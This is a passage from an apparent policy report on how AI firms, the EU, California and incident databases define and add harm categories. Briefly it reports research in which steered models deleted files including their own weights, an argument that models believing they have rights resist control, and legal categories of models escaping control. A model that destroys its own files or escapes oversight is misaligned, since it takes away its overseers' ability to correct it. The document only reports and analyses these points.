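Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, also developed a regular procedure for changing its content rules. Staff research the problem, interview outside experts, and present options to an internal policy forum. In late 2018 the company began publishing the forum's minutes, which often list the options staff considered, including leaving the rule alone. Outsiders can therefore see some of the alternatives Meta rejected, but not proposals that never reached the forum.

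The Oversight Board, which began taking cases in October 2020, provides outside review. Meta funds it through a trust, and its members include lawyers, journalists and former politicians. The board's decisions on individual posts bind Meta. Meta can also ask for a policy advisory opinion, which it doesn't have to follow but must answer publicly.

One of these opinions concerned "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". Meta removed posts that applied it to anyone on its list of dangerous individuals because it assumed the word was always praise. Meta told the Board that the word probably accounted for more removals than any other single word or phrase on its platforms. But speakers also use "shaheed" for people who die in accidents or while doing their jobs, and news reports use it without expressing approval.

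Meta gave the Board several alternatives it had already worked out, and the Board collected public comments and published its reasoning. In March 2024 the Board recommended removing the word only when the post broke another rule or showed signs of violence, such as a picture of a weapon. Meta largely agreed that July. The review took well over a year, but it corrected a category that had treated the word as having only one meaning.

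In January 2025 Meta made much larger changes without any such review. It ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful conduct, for example by allowing users to call people mentally ill because they are gay or transgender. *The New York Times* reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had prepared the changes over a few weeks with a small group. Meta justified them partly with an estimate that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. An overall error rate that high would be a good reason to review the rules, but it doesn't show which rules were wrong.

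In April 2025 the Oversight Board wrote that Meta had made the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and that it had published nothing about any earlier study of their effects on human rights. The Board asked Meta to assess those effects and report on them every six months. It could overrule Meta on particular posts but could not restore the old policy. In the 1970s, by contrast, psychiatrists who opposed their association's decision on homosexuality could force a referendum on it.

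### Two lists at OpenAI

OpenAI keeps one list of harms for routine safety tests and another for possible catastrophes. In October 2025 it announced that the routine list would also cover emotional reliance on ChatGPT and mental health emergencies that don't involve suicide, such as psychosis and mania. Reporters had described users who developed delusions during long conversations with the chatbot, and in August the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide had sued the company.

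OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI reported about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares come to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. It warned that the estimates are uncertain because such conversations are rare.

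More than 170 clinicians helped, partly by writing ideal answers and judging the chatbot's responses. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If they were choosing between two equally common verdicts, that would be a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.42 to 0.54. Experts evidently differ considerably about what a chatbot should tell someone in a crisis. The updated model gave acceptable answers about emotional reliance in 97% of OpenAI's difficult test cases, compared with 50% for its predecessor. As with Sangfor's gambling test, the score measures how well the model learned the company's definition.

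A bad result on these tests counts against a new model, so no user loses an account if a classifier mistakes affection for dependence. This makes the category much easier to adopt when the evidence is uncertain. But the announcement didn't set a score that would stop a release, so OpenAI can decide how much the category counts each time it releases a model.

OpenAI keeps its list of catastrophic risks in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers AI capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, appears to still be in force. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

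A capability must meet five criteria before OpenAI treats it as a "Tracked Category", as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains:

- Somebody can describe a plausible route from the capability to the harm.
- OpenAI can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe.
- The harm would be new, in the sense that people couldn't already cause it at the same scale or cost without advanced AI.
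- The harm would be immediate or irreversible.

Three areas meet all five of OpenAI's criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI studies others, such as AI's ability to act alone for long periods, as "Research Categories" until it understands them better. These are close to provisional categories.

The second criterion, measurability, is the most debatable. OpenAI can't set a sensible threshold for something it can't measure, but a danger can be serious even if it is hard to measure. A risk can therefore stay in the research group because nobody has built a good test for it, and the companies best placed to build one have little incentive to hurry.

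According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group applies the framework by reviewing reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then recommending to OpenAI's leaders whether the model is safe enough to release. OpenAI thanks outside researchers for helping with the revision, but its leaders make the decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

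The first version of the framework, from December 2023, also tracked persuasion. OpenAI's August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o rated the model "medium" for persuasion and "low" in the other three categories. Version 2 dropped the persuasion category. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI planned to handle persuasion through its other rules, including limits on political campaigning, and by investigating influence operations.

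There is a reasonable case for this under the criteria. Propaganda is much older than AI, and people can often correct a false belief. But cyberattacks also predate AI, and cybersecurity stayed on the list because AI could make them cheaper and larger. The same could be true of persuasion, and a manipulated election is hard to rerun. The criteria leave the Safety Advisory Group to judge how much cheaper or larger an old harm must become before it counts as new.

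OpenAI removed the persuasion category by its own decision, but within 13 months regulators had given it a reason to assess much the same risk again. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements, covers "harmful manipulation", a risk named in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes a similar compliance document that covers the same risk.

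A company can also track a risk without deciding what it will do about it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique of version 2, points out that OpenAI hadn't yet specified its response to "Critical", the higher of its two danger levels. It also finds the cybersecurity thresholds worrying. Because ratification requires stated consequences, OpenAI had only partly ratified these categories.

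### A ban on cruelty to a model

People disagree about whether a psychosis test is well designed, but there is little doubt that psychosis hurts people. Anthropic's newest category is more unusual, because its supposed victims are AI models, which may be incapable of being hurt. Anthropic announced the change in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) on 8 October, and it took effect on 12 November. The *Usage Policy* now forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The rule comes at the end of a list that also forbids bullying people, promoting suicide and glorifying cruelty to animals.

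Anthropic intends the category to be very narrow. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* quotes its explanation that the ban applies only in extreme cases, where users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". The announcement exempts frustration, pushback, dark fiction, testing and research, but the policy itself doesn't include these exemptions. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) also notes that Anthropic gives no precise threshold. Anyone applying the policy text alone would have to guess when frustration becomes "needless" cruelty.

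Claude does most of the enforcing by ending the conversation, though the user can start another one immediately. The policy also lets Anthropic suspend or close an account for any violation, but according to Tech Times UK the company hasn't confirmed whether it would do so for cruelty. Claude is the alleged target of the cruelty, and it also detects the cruelty and decides whether it broke the rule. That matters little when the penalty is a closed chat, but it would be a serious flaw in a procedure for closing accounts. Users can appeal a suspension, but an appeal can only settle whether someone broke the rule and can't change the rule itself.

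The Express Tribune's *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (2026) notes that the updated policy doesn't explicitly mention "model welfare", the idea that an AI system's own interests may deserve protection. Anthropic gave its fullest reasons in August 2025, when it first let Claude end abusive conversations. SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) recounts that the company was "highly uncertain" whether Claude had any moral status and was looking for easy ways to reduce the risk to its welfare, in case it had any. In tests before its release, Claude Opus 4 had shown an aversion to harm and "apparent distress" with users who wanted harmful content, and it tended to end such conversations when it could.

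This is a precautionary argument. It requires only some real chance that Claude is conscious and a precaution with very little downside. Letting Claude close a chat easily meets the second condition, since an abusive user loses only a few seconds. A written prohibition that could support closing an account has a greater downside, and Anthropic hasn't published new evidence that would justify it.

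Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, had attacked this approach three weeks before the announcement. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, makes three main objections:

1. The evidence is circular. Anthropic trains Claude on a document, which it calls a constitution, that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain. Claude then expresses the same uncertainty, and people treat this as a sign that it may have an inner life.
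2. Anthropic trains Claude to have human-like qualities, so it will seem to have a self and a welfare that deserve protection, whether or not it does.
3. Consciousness probably depends on biology. Living things have to keep themselves alive, and language models have no such need.

Suleyman also argues that a model trained to believe it may have rights will be much harder to control. In December, TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* reported that Suleyman, when asked whether Microsoft might adopt a similar policy, answered, "No. Not while I'm around."

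The circularity objection is strong against anything Claude says about itself. It is slightly weaker against the tests on Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic ran them in 2025, before publishing the constitution in January 2026. But earlier training could have had the same effect, and a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests might well look distressed by them without feeling anything.

Research on other companies' models avoids part of this problem. SmarterArticles describes *The Pain Axis* (2026), in which Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg examined 25 openly available models. They found an internal pattern that responded to harm aimed at the model but not to a user's suffering. When they strengthened this pattern, the models expressed worthlessness and became far more likely to delete files, including their own weights. Strengthening a pattern for fear didn't do this.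 Anthropic's constitution probably doesn't explain these results. But the models had learned from human writing about pain, and a system could represent pain in detail without feeling it.

The biological objection is plausible but doesn't support Suleyman's flat statement that AIs "are not conscious". He concedes that the science isn't settled, so Anthropic can reply that a precaution that takes little effort still makes sense. The argument about control is harder to dismiss, since it would hold even if models had feelings. But it applies mainly to what Anthropic tells Claude in training, and a company could forbid users to torment a chatbot without teaching the chatbot that it has rights.

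Another defence of the rule is that it protects people, because someone who practises cruelty on a chatbot may become crueller to others. The category would then fit Feinberg's definition of harm whether or not Claude has interests. But this defence would need evidence that the habit carries over to people, and Anthropic's published reasons concern the model's welfare instead.

### From a finding to a rule

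The same update contains the clearest link between misuse a company observed and a new section of its policy. Anthropic had found state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and invented news sites. It already banned this under its rules on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation, and it has now gathered those rules into a single section on deceptive campaigns. The new section mostly covers a known harm under a new heading, and it closely resembles Facebook's 2018 category.

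Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published an account of how a classifier's finding becomes policy. In its commitments, Anthropic writes that it regularly updates its policy to reflect "new insights into how our models are being used", without saying who reviews an unfamiliar pattern, how many cases they need, or who can reject it. It has also described how Claude's assessments of its own conversations reach the safety team, but not how they might lead to a new rule. OpenAI explains how it defines, measures and tests a mental health risk with clinicians, but that procedure begins after someone at the company has chosen the risk. Sangfor has published a fuller account of this process, though it leaves out what the staff reject.

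Companies can change their policies quickly. In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to a *New York Post* story under its rule on hacked material, and after widespread criticism it announced a narrower rule the next day. Adding categories has usually taken longer. Twitter needed more than nine months to adopt its first rule on dehumanising speech, and GIFCT widened its taxonomy more than two years after the Christchurch attack. Much of that time went on consultation, which changed Twitter's rule.

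Rejected proposals are much harder to find than adopted ones. Meta's minutes and its requests to the Oversight Board are partial exceptions, and GIFCT published advice that readers could compare with its decision. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the categories they adopt, and sometimes ones they drop, but they apparently don't publish a list of those they rejected. By contrast, the DSM's editors have reported how many proposals they received and how many they sent back.

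Companies have one good reason for secrecy: scammers could use a list of scams that companies had decided not to police. That concern applies to fraud and weapons, but it gives Anthropic little reason to withhold the other versions of the cruelty rule that it considered, or its explanation for rejecting them.

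## How law adds categories of prohibited or high-risk AI

The EU is more open than AI companies about the categories it rejects. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) reviews AI uses that governments, companies and members of the public wanted the EU to ban or regulate, and explains why the Commission did not act on most of them.

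The EU's AI Act contains two lists. Article 5 lists prohibited practices, such as using AI to read employees' emotions at work. Annex III lists "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications. High-risk uses are legal if developers and users meet requirements such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add a high-risk use itself. The European Parliament and the Council, where member states' ministers vote, have to pass a law to add a prohibition.

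### Adding a high-risk use

The Commission adds a high-risk use through a delegated act, which changes part of a law under a power the legislators have given it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* lists two conditions. The use must fall within one of the eight areas in Annex III, such as education, employment or border control. It must also pose at least as much risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already listed.

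The Commission has to consider 11 criteria when it judges the risk, including how widely people use the system, whether it has already hurt anyone, whether those affected can opt out, how easily someone could reverse a bad result, and what good the system does. To remove a use, the Commission has to show that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it wouldn't lower the overall level of protection.

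The comparison with existing entries usefully stops the Commission from adding something merely because it is new or in the news, a check that company taxonomies mostly lack. But it also carries forward any mistakes in the original list. If the legislators included a fairly harmless use in 2024, the standard for later additions is too low.

Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. An objection from either one stops the change, and either can also take the power away from the Commission.

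The European Commission can't add a ninth area itself, because that takes legislation. *Article 112* requires the Commission to consider the need for new areas by August 2028 and every four years after that. Similarly, Sangfor's staff can add scenarios only under ten fixed headings.

The Commission also doesn't appear to have added or removed a use through the delegated route so far. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the later date for Article 7 as well.

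The Commission's power to amend the list also leaves companies unsure which requirements they will face and what records to keep, as Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*. The veto period reduces this uncertainty by giving companies some warning.

The EU's treaties explain part of the difference between the two lists. They let legislators delegate only "non-essential" parts of a law, and in 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that rules requiring political choices are essential. Banning a product is much closer to a political choice than adding it to a list of regulated products.

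### The first yearly review

Article 112 also requires the Commission to assess both lists once a year. The first assessment came out on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force, and most of its evidence was about a year old. Commission staff had questioned the member states in May and June 2025, held a public consultation that summer, and examined 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025.

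The consultation drew 547 responses. Slightly more than 10% proposed new prohibitions, and about 20% wanted changes to the high-risk list. The Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the current list, so these figures don't show that nearly 90% of respondents approved of the prohibitions.

The Act has no written criteria for new prohibitions, so the Commission inferred two from the Act's purpose. The practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights in a way that Article 5 doesn't cover, and other EU laws must not fully cover it either. The table shows how the Commission dealt with some of the proposals for both lists.

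| Proposal | The Commission's response |
|---|---|
| Ban AI designed to develop or spread malware | Other EU laws seem to cover it; keep watching |
| Ban emotion recognition in migration | No evidence that the high-risk rules are too weak; keep watching |
| Treat therapy chatbots as high-risk | Most fit none of the listed uses; keep watching |
| Treat AI that helps decide on firearms or driving licences as high-risk | Little evidence of sufficient risk; keep watching |
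| Treat AI tools for independent learners as high-risk | Usually less risky than the listed uses; no incidents found |
| Ban tools that make sexual deepfakes of real people | Existing prohibitions don't cover them; a potential gap |

Most member states that answered thought it was too early to change either list. When the Commission asked them about prohibitions in May 2025, the existing ones had applied for just over three months and nobody could yet enforce them. That is a fair reason not to revise a prohibition whose effects are still unknown, but a weaker reason to delay addressing a harm that no prohibition covers, because enforcing the existing ones wouldn't reveal much about that harm.

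The Commission wants to collect evidence on therapy chatbots over the coming years, while OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance in October 2025, within months of the first widely reported cases. OpenAI could move faster partly because no one else has to follow its tests.

### The ban on nudification apps

The last proposal in the table, on nudification apps, has since become law. These apps turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. They have existed since at least 2019, when DeepNude appeared and its developer withdrew it within days.

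The AI Act already prohibited AI that manipulates people, or exploits their vulnerabilities, in ways that cause significant harm. The Commission concluded that this didn't cover nudification apps, because they don't manipulate the person in the picture into doing anything. That person may not know the picture exists.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a bill to simplify the Act and postpone parts of it. The proposal contained no ban on nudification, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Around the new year, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and in some cases children in photographs, which caused an international outcry. In March 2026 the Council and Parliament each added a ban to the bill, ten months after most of the member states' representatives had seen no need to change the list.

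Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* dates the deal to 7 May. The Commission's yearly review reported a potential gap 13 days after the legislators had agreed to close it. Staff had probably written most of the review earlier, since it still describes the bill as under negotiation. Even so, the ban seems to have come from a scandal and a convenient bill, with little influence from the review.

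Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) was signed on 8 July. The ban took effect on 2 December, about nine months after the two institutions first proposed it. That is quick for EU legislation, partly because the bill had to pass before 2 August, when the rules it postponed would otherwise have begun to apply. Normally only the Commission can propose an EU law, so a harm discovered when no suitable bill is under way could take much longer to ban.

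The new category covers realistic images, video or audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. It excludes cartoons, as well as edits that don't expose more of the body, such as changing the background. A second ban covers child sexual abuse material.

A company may not sell a system made for either purpose. It also may not sell a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. The possible safeguards listed in the regulation include content classifiers, training a model to refuse, and limiting what users can do. A provider of image generators therefore now has a legal reason to add this category to its safety classifier, whatever its previous policy was.

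The ban on using these systems is narrower. It applies only to a "deployer" who intends to make such material, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who uses AI to make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph doesn't break this rule, but may well be committing a crime under national law.

Enforcement of the EU's nudification ban has barely begun. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that a study commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament found nine of the ten most popular nudification sites still online on the afternoon of 2 December, the ban's first day. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The study shows that the operators of those nine sites hadn't used the four months since the ban's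 publication to comply, though a first-day check can't show whether the ban will work. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of these tools.

The Commission also hasn't settled how to interpret the ban. It is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). For now, providers have to decide for themselves what counts as a "reasonable" safeguard, and the final guidelines may define it differently.

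### Risks that developers have to look for

The AI Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, separately from its lists of prohibited and high-risk uses. Developers of the most capable models must assess "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that arise from the models' advanced capabilities. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this.

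The code requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Waibl and colleagues left loss of control out of their benchmark because that risk doesn't apply to testing the filters that screen requests and answers.

Signatories also have to look for other risks, in three steps:

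1. They list risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They use what they know about their own and similar models, along with any information from the Commission's AI Office.
2. They examine the features of each risk, such as how fast the harm could spread and whether anyone could undo it.
3. They decide which of the risks are systemic. Those then go through the same assessment as the four named ones.

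The code's examples of risks to consider in the first step include threats to public mental health, concentration of power, and intimate images made without consent, so it mentioned nudification a year before legislators prohibited it. xAI, the company behind Grok, had signed the code's safety chapter, but that didn't prevent the episode on X. Developers judge for themselves whether a listed risk is systemic, and the AI Office couldn't fine anyone under these rules until August 2026.

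Signatories send the AI Office their risk framework and a report on each model for review, and they normally also have to bring in independent evaluators. The Office can demand more information, test a model itself, and impose fines. But the public may see only summaries, so outsiders will struggle to tell which additional risks a developer considered and dismissed.

A risk that one developer finds becomes a category for that developer but isn't added to the code's list, and a competitor with a similar model can reach the opposite conclusion. This is a sensible way to search for unfamiliar harms, because the developer knows its model best and doesn't have to wait for a committee, but a poor way to decide which harms every company must guard against.

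### California's fixed definition

California chose a closed definition. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour by the model:

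- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

Nudification is outside this definition, however many people it hurts, because the injuries come from thousands of separate incidents and the behaviour isn't one of the three. The same is true of a chatbot that worsens many users' delusions one at a time. (California has other laws on sexual deepfakes.)

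Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These definitions depend on computing power and revenue, and they determine which companies the law covers. The department has no duty to review the definition of catastrophic risk, which sets the harms the law covers. The legislature would have to pass a law to change any of these definitions.

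Developers benefit from knowing exactly what they must assess, and a regulator can't stretch the law to cover whatever is in the news. That is reasonable for a law about rare disasters, but the legislature would have to amend the law to cover a new kind of disaster, even one that developers clearly foresaw.

### What the time pays for

| Change | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Publication, July 2024 | 3 years and 3 months |
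| Ban on nudification apps | Added to a bill, March 2026 | Takes effect, December 2026 | About 9 months |
| Code of practice | Drafting begins, September 2024 | Publication, July 2025 | About 9 months |
| SB 53 | Introduced, January 2025 | Takes effect, January 2026 | About 12 months |
| New high-risk use under the AI Act | Commission adopts a delegated act | Veto period ends | Usually 3 to 6 months, after preparation |

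Even the shortest of these periods is about a hundred times longer than the 16 to 24 hours Sangfor needs to update its guardrail. The EU banned nudification apps more than seven years after DeepNude appeared.

Companies get several protections. The ban was published more than four months before it applied. The European Parliament and Council of the EU had to give reasons for it, including why it is a justified limit on freedom of expression. Where the AI Office enforces the ban, it must send a company its preliminary findings before ruling against the company, and the Court of Justice can cancel or reduce any fine.

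A company can also challenge the rule itself, whereas a Claude user whom Anthropic suspends for cruelty can only dispute whether the cruelty took place. The company can ask the EU's courts to annul a delegated act that directly affects it, or dispute legislation in a national court, which may refer the question to the Court of Justice.

A company can block a harm before any law requires it, so slow legislation doesn't have to delay protection everywhere. Many image generators blocked requests to undress people in photographs long before December 2026. The law matters most for companies that wouldn't have blocked these requests voluntarily, including those whose whole business is nudification.

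But most of these protections cover the company, not the people who use its classifier. Suppose a provider tightens its filter to comply with the ban and starts blocking a surgeon who wants to show a consenting patient the likely result of breast reconstruction. The ban doesn't cover medical images made with the patient's consent, but the provider doesn't break it by blocking them, and the regulation gives the surgeon no way to have the filter corrected.

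## How incident databases handle new harms

The European Commission's yearly review of the AI Act drew partly on incident reports. Several organisations collect such reports in public databases. Each record describes something that went wrong with an AI system, or nearly did, and links to news articles or other documents about it. Adding a record doesn't cause anyone to lose an account, so editors can list a harm before anyone agrees what to call it.

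### What the databases record

The AI Incident Database (AIID) accepts reports from anyone, and its editors also look for incidents. It opened in November 2020 and contained more than 1,200 incidents by 2025, according to CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) quotes the AIID's definition of an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and involves an AI system.

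Under that definition, an incident doesn't have to fit a category. Editors admit it first, and others may classify it later, so an unfamiliar harm can get in as easily as a familiar one. The databases also start from what happened to people. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) mentions a 2019 deepfake scam that cost a British company several hundred thousand dollars. A safety classifier on the scammers' software might have received only a request to imitate somebody's voice.

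The AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes submissions from the public. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers news reports and groups those about the same event. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined all three sources and merged the duplicates, leaving 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Of these, 6,129 came only from the OECD monitor.

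Incident databases record new harms earlier than official lists do, but only after somebody has noticed the harm and, usually, a journalist has written about it. When Hoffmann and Frase checked in March 2023, more than 99% of AIID's reports were in English. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) add, in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, that news coverage favours sudden, dramatic events over slow and widespread ones. A database may therefore list a death after long conversations with a chatbot within days, and may never list a gradual loss of skills among office workers.

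### Several taxonomies, none official

The AI Incident Database (AIID) names three taxonomies in its *List of taxonomies*. One, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts incidents by harm. Goals, Methods, and Failures sorts them by technical cause. The third is the MIT risk list against which Rowe and colleagues evaluated their Reddit taxonomy. AIID requires each taxonomy to be good and complete enough for inclusion, but its contributors remain responsible for it. AIID staff therefore ratify whole taxonomies and leave individual categories to others. Sidhu and colleagues attribute this arrangement to the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

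CSET's framework encourages such differences by letting anyone add categories, as long as they define and document them. In it, Hoffmann and Frase separate tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights, because their annotators agreed most readily about deaths and disagreed more about intangible harm. In one case, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others might argue that the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress.

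CSET included psychological harm in its first taxonomy for the AI Incident Database (AIID), which annotators applied to 100 incidents, but left it out of the second edition. AIID's *CSETv0* shows 18 incidents in the category, one fewer than the most common type of harm. Hoffmann and Frase explain that they chose intangible harms that were fairly frequent, interested policymakers, and were fairly easy to assess. Psychological harm had been frequent, so it was more likely left out because it is hard to judge from news reports. Omitting it made the data more consistent, but anyone counting harms with the second edition would find no psychological harm.

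### The categories MIT added

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate the harm in every AIID incident. The tracker began with 10 categories based on CSET's work and now has 13. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* lists the additions as psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

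The MIT team says that the three categories "were added for this tracker", but not who decided this, why or when. The change was probably recent, because *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (September 2026) analyses an export of 1,498 incidents that still had ten types of harm. The team also doesn't say whether it relabelled old incidents, but it describes every incident as rated across all 13 categories, which suggests that the software relabelled them.

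Two of the additions seem to be split off from an existing category rather than newly identified harms. CSET's "detrimental content" category already covered misinformation and child sexual abuse material, as the AI Incident Database's copy of the definition shows. There are good reasons to count the abuse material separately, since American providers are legally required to report it. Psychological harm was also an obvious gap after the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide. But outsiders can't tell whether these were the team's reasons, or which other categories it considered and rejected.

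The rating scale, which runs from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic", adds a further problem because "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. If a journalist covering a wrongful arrest in 2019 did not ask how the person felt afterwards, the incident would get the same psychological harm rating as one in which the person was not distressed. A rise in recorded psychological harm since then could partly reflect changes in what journalists ask about.

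### How the language model labels an incident

Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes the tracker's original pipeline, which called Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice for each incident:

1. The model read the reports, summarised the incident, identified the harms in each category, and assigned a type of risk and a cause.
2. In a separate call, the model rated the severity of each harm. It saw only structured information about the harms, because commentary in the original reports had led to misclassifications.

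The model also gave a short reason for each decision, so a reader could see where it had gone wrong. A company called Arcola AI now runs the pipeline and may have changed it.

Separating the steps is sensible because an angry article shouldn't raise the severity score by itself. But the second step can rate only the harms that the first one passes on. When the list had ten categories, the first step had to put a frightened user's distress under a heading such as "Toxic or malicious content" or leave it out. If the distress was left out, the second step couldn't add it back.

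There is little evidence on the pipeline's accuracy. Mylius's spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, a large error on a five-point scale. Errors were more common in categories that depend on interpretation. The tracker's taxonomy page now reports that the software agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, and says an article will follow. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* still describes a systematic validation study as unfinished. The pages may differ because one is older, but neither gives a figure.

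The comparison with two experts means little until readers know how well the experts agree with each other. CSET's experience suggests they might often disagree about psychological harm. If they do, software could match them and still be unreliable on the new categories.

Allmendinger and colleagues did publish figures for their own labelling. On 100 incidents, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with a human coder with a kappa of 0.92 across all the labels. A smaller Claude model agreed with Opus on the type of risk with a kappa of 0.88 to 0.90. These high scores show that a current model can apply a fixed list consistently, though there was only one human coder and two models from the same company may share mistakes.

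### A taxonomy by open call

Volunteers developed AIAAIC's taxonomy of harms. AIAAIC issued an open call in June 2023, and more than 25 people from various countries and professions answered. According to *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024), the group met at least every two weeks and made decisions by "rough consensus", a practice borrowed from internet engineers. It also surveyed about 50 people, most of them users of the repository, and asked outside experts to comment on a draft.

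The volunteers then tested their definitions on 39 real incidents, producing more than 1,000 annotations in nine rounds. Their software calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between annotators, for each incident, and they revised the definitions that caused disagreement. The resulting taxonomy has nine types of harm, including psychological harm and loss of autonomy, divided into 69 specific harms.

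This is the best documented of the three approaches, and people who disagreed had a regular chance to object. But the volunteers chose themselves, and nobody outside the group had tested the taxonomy when they published it. The work took hundreds of hours, and Abercrombie and colleagues doubt they can sustain that effort, although they expect to need to add new types of harm.

The databases also record different information. *AI Harmonics* (2025) points out that AIAAIC records who was harmed, while the MIT tracker rates the severity of each harm without specifying the affected groups. A researcher would have to start with AIAAIC to learn which harms fall mainly on children, and would start with the tracker to find the most severe ones.

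### One incident, many labels

In November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. The student was frightened but not physically hurt. The table applies published definitions to the incident, including the legal ones that Sidhu and colleagues compare. The organisations' own records could differ from the table.

| Scheme | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| AIID's definition | An incident, since somebody alleged harm |
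| CSET, first edition | Psychological harm |
| CSET, second edition | Detrimental content |
| MIT risk list | Exposure to toxic content |
| MIT tracker, ten categories | Toxic or malicious content |
| MIT tracker, 13 categories | The same, plus psychological harm |
| AIAAIC | Psychological harm, with physical harm as a possibility |
| OECD's definition | An incident if fear counts as harm to health, otherwise a hazard |
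| EU AI Act | Not a "serious incident", unless the student's health suffered seriously |
| California's SB 53 | Not a "critical safety incident" |

People using these schemes could agree on the facts and still classify the incident differently. Some of the differences arise because the MIT risk list describes what the chatbot did, while AIAAIC's list describes what happened to the student. The legal definitions differ because they create duties. Under the AI Act, a provider has to report a serious incident within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

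Even when people agree on a definition, their counts can differ. Mengesha and colleagues asked how many conversations a year involved a chatbot encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicide or self-harm when American users sought support. A language model searching AIID found two matching records for 2024, each describing one death. For 2025 it found 12 records and estimated that they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

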